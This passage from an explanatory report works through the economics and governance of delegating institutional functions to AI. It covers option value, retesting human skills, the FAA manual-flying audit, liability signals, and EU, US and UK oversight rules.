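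Applied to the example, suppose that delegation is irreversible, waiting teaches nothing, and the chance of learning equals the share *x* that the institution delegates this year. If it learns nothing, it delegates the rest next year. The expected value is

12 + 40*x* − 30*x*²

This is highest, at about 25.3, when *x* is two thirds. Delegating everything gives 22 and delegating nothing gives 12. The institution learns more from a larger trial but exposes more of the work to a loss it can't undo, so the best choice is to delegate only part of the work.

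Attanasi and Montesano find that the chance to learn by developing can lead an owner to develop less. The same can happen with delegation. Suppose the institution has a 30% chance of learning the answer from others by next year, whatever it does. Waiting is then worth 21 and delegating everything is worth 22, so it delegates everything. Now suppose that delegating a share *x* adds 30*x* percentage points to the chance of learning. The best share is then about 56% rather than 100%. Delegating that share is worth 23.8, so the testing value is 1.8.

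Some problems take longer than a year to appear, or appear only at full scale. If a system makes a serious error once in 10,000 cases, a trial of 1,000 cases has only about a 10% chance of including one. Expanding a trial also leaves people with less practice, so the institution should re-estimate *K* after each expansion.

### When waiting does harm

Delay can also do irreversible harm, which the example so far leaves out. OECD's *Quasi-option value*, a chapter of a manual on cost-benefit analysis, makes this point about climate change. A government that postpones action can avoid spending money it will never recover, but the warming that occurs in the meantime may also be permanent. Likewise, a hospital that waits another year for better evidence on a diagnostic system may lose patients whom the system would have saved.

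Preventing these deaths should count as a benefit of delegating now. Suppose the hospital values preventing this year's harm at 25, in addition to the 10 in savings. The first year's benefit is 35, which exceeds even the hurdle of 30 for an irreversible delegation. Delegating now would be worth 47, compared with 42 for waiting. The hospital might still prefer a trial, but it should count the harm that the system would have prevented among patients left out of the trial.

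A bad system can also cause deaths before the hospital takes the function back, and restoring the function won't reverse them. The hospital should include that harm in *K*, because counting only the deaths from delay or only the deaths from delegation would be inconsistent. If the hospital doesn't want to put a monetary value on deaths, it can report the expected number under each choice alongside the financial result.

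### When nobody knows the probabilities

The 30% chance of a bad outcome may be little more than a guess, because institutions have short records of using these systems. Instead of relying on a single figure, an institution can calculate how high the probability could be before waiting became the better choice. If the probability of the bad case is *q* and the amounts stay the same, delegating now is better than waiting with learning when *qK* is less than 10.

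The institution should delegate now only if it believes that *q* is below 12.5% when *K* is 80, or below 50% when *K* is 20. Suppose one manager puts *q* at 20% and another puts it at 40%. If *K* were 30, the first would want to delegate and the second would want to wait. If the institution cut *K* to 20, both would want to delegate. Lowering the cost of switching back can therefore help people agree on whether to delegate even if they still disagree about the system's risks.

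The OECD notes that waiting may still help when nobody knows the probabilities, because it can provide information about them. If no available information could reduce the uncertainty, waiting has no quasi-option value, but retained capacity would still be useful. Retained capacity also protects against failures that nobody thought to include in the calculation, so its true value may be higher than the calculated one.

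### Is quasi-option value useful in practice?

*Dixit-Pindyck and Arrow-Fisher-Hanemann-Henry Option Concepts in a Finance Framework* (2015) argues that quasi-option value has limited use in applied work, mainly because an analyst must add the simple option value to it before deciding, which amounts to the same comparison as the Dixit-Pindyck method. The paper also objects that quasi-option value ignores current benefits. If the AI system's saving this year rose from 10 to 20, the case for waiting would weaken and the Dixit-Pindyck value would fall from 20 to 10, but the quasi-option value would still be 30. Quasi-option value also requires a fixed date for the later decision, whereas many institutions could delegate at any time.

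The paper illustrates the difference with a factory that costs 1,600 to build and makes one product a year. The product sells for 200 now, and from next year it will sell for either 100 or 300 forever, with equal probability. At an interest rate of 10%, building now is worth 600, while waiting a year to see the price is worth 773. The Dixit-Pindyck value is 173, the amount the investor gains by waiting instead of building now. The quasi-option value is 227, the amount she gains by learning the price if she waits, since waiting without learning is worth 545. She would never choose to wait without learning, because building now is worth more, so the 227 doesn't measure her gain from waiting instead of building now.

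According to an environmental valuation textbook quoted by the OECD, a decision-maker who already identifies the best sequence of choices has no reason to calculate quasi-option value. The textbook also warns against adding it to a cost-benefit analysis as a separate benefit. In the example, the 42 from waiting already includes the value of learning, so adding another 30 would count that value twice.

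Few estimates exist of what the option to reverse a decision is worth, and they vary. According to the OECD, a study of Costa Rican forests found that uncertainty justified more conservation, but that valuing the forests properly mattered considerably more. In a survey of 158 people about cleaning up a lake in Iowa, the cost of committing before they could learn more came to over 75% of what they were willing to pay on average. Neither result is much help in valuing the option for AI systems, so an institution would have to make its own estimate.

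Traeger replies that the two measures serve different purposes. The Dixit-Pindyck value is probably the simpler guide to a decision, but the quasi-option value and the simple option value together explain the reasons for it. This matters for delegation because people often disagree about whether waiting would teach them anything. A manager who knows only that the Dixit-Pindyck value is 20 can't tell how much of it depends on learning. If she also knows that waiting is worth 12 without learning and that learning adds 30, she can see that waiting isn't justified if no new information arrives. She can then ask whether a trial would provide that information sooner, and how much the institution should spend on keeping the trial reversible.

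## Setting requirements and checking that they are met

Once an institution knows the cost and value of keeping each function reversible, it can decide which ones people must be able to take back from AI. It is unlikely to choose all of them, because keeping a function reversible costs money every year, whether or not the AI system fails.

### The case for letting some functions go

The benefits office would pay €10.35 million a year for a 94% chance of restoring its service in time. If it expects to lose its AI system suddenly once in 50 years, the expense is justified only if failing to restore the service in time would do at least €550 million of harm. That is about €4,800 for each of the 115,000 decisions by which the office would otherwise fall short. A family can lose its home because of a late decision, but most late decisions do much less damage. The office might do better to plan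 provisional payments to everyone who is waiting.

Keeping people in practice can also harm those they serve. Suppose an AI system finds 90% of cancers and radiologists working alone find 80%. If radiologists stayed in practice by reading scans without the system, they would miss 100 more cancers than it would for every 1,000 women with cancer. A hospital could avoid most of this harm by running the system after the radiologist has recorded an opinion, but it would then pay for both readings.

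Societies have abandoned many skills without regret. Few engineers can still use a slide rule, and telephone companies don't keep switchboard operators in case the automatic exchanges fail. An institution can more safely lose the ability to perform a function without AI if the public could wait while people relearned it, or if simple non-AI software could do the work.

### The case for keeping others

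If an ambulance service couldn't send out crews without its AI system, people could die within hours of a failure, and later payments would not undo the harm. Keeping staff who can do the work without AI also matters more when many institutions could lose their AI systems at once, because none of them would have staff to lend. A government may therefore want each office to keep more caseworkers than the office would choose to.

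Control over some functions matters even if the AI system never fails. A government that can't judge court cases or count votes without a particular system is in a weak position to refuse the supplier's terms. This fits Kulveit and colleagues' argument that people keep some influence over institutions because institutions need their work. But if every function counted as essential to human control, an institution could never delegate any of them irreversibly, so a legislature has to specify which ones are essential.

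An institution may also decide that it needs a skill it has dropped. The US Navy stopped training its officers in celestial navigation, which uses the sun and stars to find a ship's position, around the turn of the century. It began restoring the training in the 2010s, partly because an enemy could disrupt satellite signals. The method is recorded in printed tables, and a short course can teach the basics. If a hospital's radiologists stopped reading mammograms, the decision would be harder to reverse, because radiologists need years of supervised practice.

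### Setting the required probability

A requirement should specify a minimum service, a tolerance and a probability. The benefits office might require at least a 90% probability that, within three months of a sudden loss of the AI system, people can decide 6,000 claims a week.

The probability follows from how often the office is willing to fail. If it expects *λ* sudden losses a year and will accept at most *F* failures a year to restore the service in time, the required probability is

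*p* = 1 − *F* / *λ*

If the office expects a sudden loss once in 50 years and accepts a failure once in 500, *p* is 1 − 0.002 / 0.02, or 90%. The office would meet this with 267 caseworkers but not with 250. If it expected a sudden loss once in ten years, *p* would be 98% and the office would need 284 caseworkers.

The office saves money on salaries, but claimants bear most of the harm from a failure. A regulator or legislature should therefore set the acceptable failure rate, or at least approve it.

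### How often to retest

The next test should come early enough for the institution to correct a decline before people fall below the standard. If *s* is the latest score, *m* the standard, *e* the margin of error, *r* the fastest plausible decline per year and *L* the time that retraining takes, the longest safe interval in years is

*t* = (*s* − *m* − *e*) / *r* − *L*

Suppose radiologists find 86% of cancers unaided, with a margin of error of 3 points, and the standard is 80%. Their true score could be as low as 83%. If it could fall by up to 4 points a year, it could reach the standard in nine months. Retraining takes three of those months, so the interval between tests should be no more than six months. A margin of 3 points requires about 500 readings of scans with cancer, so a small hospital may be unable to test precisely enough to justify a long interval.

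The value of *r* is the weakest part of the calculation, because nobody has measured it well for professionals who work with AI. A hospital could start with a short interval between tests and lengthen it if its own scores are stable. It should also retest early after a major software update or after several experienced readers leave. Payroll and demand records can show most changes in manual capacity every month, without a test.

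### When to stop delegating

The same formula can provide a stopping rule. If the radiologists' next score is 84%, the interval falls to zero. They still meet the standard, but they could drop below it by the time retraining takes effect. The hospital should start retraining at once, stop giving the AI system more of the work, and replace every reader who leaves. If the score falls below 80%, the hospital should also return some of the reading to the radiologists until their score recovers.

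A missed drill should count as a failed one, or managers could avoid a bad result by postponing the drill. Further delegation should also stop if the number of people who can teach the work falls, even if test scores are good, because returning the work to people would take longer.

If the AI system does the work better than people, stopping further delegation leaves some of it done less well. The hospital's board may decide that the benefit to patients justifies a lower standard, but it should record who made that decision and why, so that it doesn't simply lower the standard to match each poor result.

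### The 2016 audit of manual flying

American aviation shows how a regulator can require a skill without knowing whether people still have it. *Enhanced FAA Oversight Could Reduce Hazards*, a 2016 audit by the US Transportation Department's inspector general, examined how the Federal Aviation Administration checked whether airline pilots could manage without automation. The auditors visited nine airlines, chosen at random from 81.

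The FAA estimated that automation was on for 90% of flight time, but no industry-wide analysis existed to confirm this. Only two of the nine airlines had analysed how much their pilots used the autopilot. In 2013 the FAA had encouraged airlines to let pilots fly by hand more often, but it had not found out whether they did. One airline allowed hand-flying only in "low-threat" environments, and its managers told the auditors that their pilots rarely, if ever, flew in them.

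The FAA also lacked a sufficient process for assessing the skill. It required pilots to prove they were proficient in take-offs, landings and abnormal events, but let them use varying amounts of automation. A pilot who examined others on the FAA's behalf said most "turn on the autopilot as soon as they can" during a check, to reduce the chance of a mistake. None of the nine airlines' initial simulator programmes specified how much time pilots had to spend on manual flying. FAA inspectors said they didn't know how to assess whether a pilot was monitoring the aircraft properly, beyond listening for the required spoken calls.

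The inspector general recommended measures of how well pilots monitor, and standards for judging whether they get enough manual training. The FAA agreed to write guidance on monitoring but rejected metrics as the basis for training. On manual flying, it cited its 2013 rule, which added exercises such as hand-flown departures and arrivals. The inspector general left both recommendations open, partly because the FAA had not explained how it knew the extra exercises would be enough.

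Airlines had until 2019 to comply with that rule. In 2022 the FAA published *Flightpath Management*, a circular that addresses several of the audit's criticisms. It recommends that airlines encourage pilots to fly whole departures and arrivals by hand at least periodically, and that they regularly evaluate this skill. It warns that many of the standard exercises may not measure underlying skill because pilots know them well, and suggests adding unexpected ones. It also suggests that the test begin during the descent, because an examiner who watches only the last few miles of a hand-flown landing learns little about whether the pilot can plan the descent, talk to controllers and manage speed at the same time.

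The FAA also advises against quotas, such as ten hours of manual flying a month, unless validated scientific evidence supports them. By that standard, a hospital should not adopt Bauer's figure of nine scans in ten as a requirement, because it depends on assumed rates of learning and forgetting.

The circular is advisory, so it can't require an airline to report how often its pilots fly by hand. The survey Halldale reported suggests that some airlines still know little about their pilots' manual skills. An institution that delegates work to AI can avoid this problem by recording from the first day who handled each case and what help they had.

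### Incentives to overstate reversibility

A manager who says her staff could take a function back can cut salaries now, and may have left by the time anyone needs to do it. An AI supplier also benefits if customers believe they could easily leave. A department that wants more staff has the opposite incentive and could do badly in a drill on purpose, so an assessor should look for exaggeration in both directions.

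Managers can't prepare for an unannounced drill. The assessor should choose the date and tell only the people needed to keep the drill safe.

An outside assessor has less reason to please the manager, particularly if a regulator or insurer appoints and pays the assessor. But independence isn't enough, as the FAA's inspectors showed. An assessor who has never decided benefit claims may not notice that caseworkers are setting the difficult ones aside.

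The assessor should also choose the staff and sites at random. Suppose a company says that all 20 of its sites could work without AI, but four of them could not. If the company chooses which five sites the assessor visits, it can hide those four. If the assessor draws five at random, the chance of missing all four is 28%, and with ten it is 4%. On arrival, the assessor should compare the people present with an ordinary week's roster, in case the company has brought in its best workers from other sites.

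A summary report can leave out postponed cases or count a case that somebody later had to correct. The assessor therefore needs the raw records, including when each case began and ended and who handled it. The AI supplier's usage records can show whether staff consulted the system during the drill, but not whether someone used a different chatbot on a personal phone, so observers in the room have to check for that.

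### Liability as a signal of retained skill

Customers of an accountant or software firm usually can't hold drills. They also can't judge the staff's skill from the work they receive, because AI can make the output of skilled and unskilled firms look equally good. In *The Institutional Window*, Bauer examines whether a firm could instead demonstrate its skill by accepting liability for errors.

Suppose the AI system fails in a proportion *π* of cases, and the firm's staff catch a proportion *ρ* of those failures. If the customer can prove fault with probability *θ* and the firm has promised to pay *Λ* for each proven failure, the promise costs the firm, on average per case,

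*θπ*(1 − *ρ*)*Λ*

If *π* is 10%, *θ* is 50% and *Λ* is €10,000, a firm whose staff catch 80% of failures expects to pay €100 a case, and one whose staff catch 20% expects to pay €400. If customers will pay €200 more for a service with this promise, only the more skilled firm profits from offering it. Customers could therefore take the promise as evidence of skill.

Contract law limits how large such a promise can be. A customer who can prove only half of all failures would need twice the loss for each proven failure to be fully compensated on average. American courts may refuse to enforce agreed damages that are unreasonably large compared with the loss. English courts allow more, and in one recent case upheld a default interest rate four times the standard rate. If a promise is so small that suing would cost more than the customer could recover, it costs the firm nothing, so an unskilled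 firm can make it too.

The law can also prevent a firm from choosing a low cap on its liability. In Germany, courts strike out a cap in standard contract terms if it doesn't cover the typical foreseeable damage, which leaves the firm with unlimited liability. Less skilled firms therefore can't reveal themselves by choosing a low cap.

A promise to pay also conveys little if the provider couldn't pay or wouldn't have to. Bauer assumes that an error in social work does €40,000 of harm but that an individual social worker could pay only €2,500. In England's National Health Service, a state scheme pays negligence claims from a common pool and, in Bauer's account, doesn't charge each provider according to its own risk, so a provider whose staff lost their skills would pay no more. Liability insurance could keep the promise informative if insurers assessed each firm's skill and set its premium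 accordingly.

The parameters in Bauer's model are set roughly rather than estimated, but contract data suggest that firms rarely use liability to signal their skill. In a benchmark of 16,140 business-software agreements signed between June 2025 and June 2026, 99% capped liability at a multiple of the fees, and 96% of those set the cap equal to the fees. Customers can't use the cap to tell skilled firms from unskilled ones if nearly all firms offer the same one.

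Even if the signal worked, it would show only that staff catch errors while the AI system is running. A firm with five excellent reviewers might safely accept a large liability but still need 50 people to do the work without AI.

### What the oversight rules require

The EU AI Act applies its strictest rules to systems it classes as high-risk. Under Article 14, the people who oversee such a system must be able to interpret its output, decide not to use the system, override or reverse its decisions, and stop it in a safe state. Article 26 requires the institution using the system to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support.

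These articles require overseers to be competent to oversee the system, as well as formally authorized, but they don't require enough people to replace it. A lender could comply with one well-trained underwriter who can stop a system that decides 3,000 applications a week. Stopping it would leave the lender in a safe state, but 3,000 applicants a week would be waiting for an answer.

The rules also do not apply yet. According to the European Parliament's timeline, a July 2026 amendment postponed them until 2 December 2027 for uses such as recruitment, credit scoring and law enforcement, and until 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products such as medical devices. Legal 500's *The EU AI Act After The Digital Omnibus* (2026) explains that systems already on the market by the relevant date are covered only if their design later changes significantly, although systems for public authorities have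 a separate rule. A lender that installs a credit-scoring system in early 2027 and leaves its design unchanged may therefore never have to meet these requirements.

The amendment, Regulation (EU) 2026/1744, also weakened a duty that covers all AI systems. Institutions previously had to ensure that their staff had sufficient "AI literacy". They now have to take measures to support its development, but do not have to show that these measures improved it.

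In April 2025, the White House budget office issued guidance to US federal agencies on high-impact AI, meaning systems whose output is a principal basis for decisions with significant effects on people's rights or safety. Agencies must train and assess the staff who operate these systems, provide suitable human oversight, and stop using any system that doesn't meet the guidance's minimum practices. If an agency stopped using a system, people would immediately need to do the work, but training staff to interpret a system's output doesn't show that they could produce it themselves.

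British financial rules come closer to requiring demonstrated capacity, because firms must show that important services would stay within their impact tolerances during a severe disruption. But a bank can meet these rules by switching to another AI supplier. *The AI Resilience Gap* observes that the rules are already in force, so firms can't postpone the work until the AI Act's requirements apply. It adds that the teams responsible for AI governance and for resilience rarely share a register, so an AI system can pass every review of its fairness and accuracy without anyone asking how the service would continue if the system failed.

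American aviation rules require a person to demonstrate the skill, but only in set exercises. A regulator could extend that approach to AI by requiring the lender to show, in an unannounced drill, that its own staff can decide 3,000 applications a week within the tolerance.
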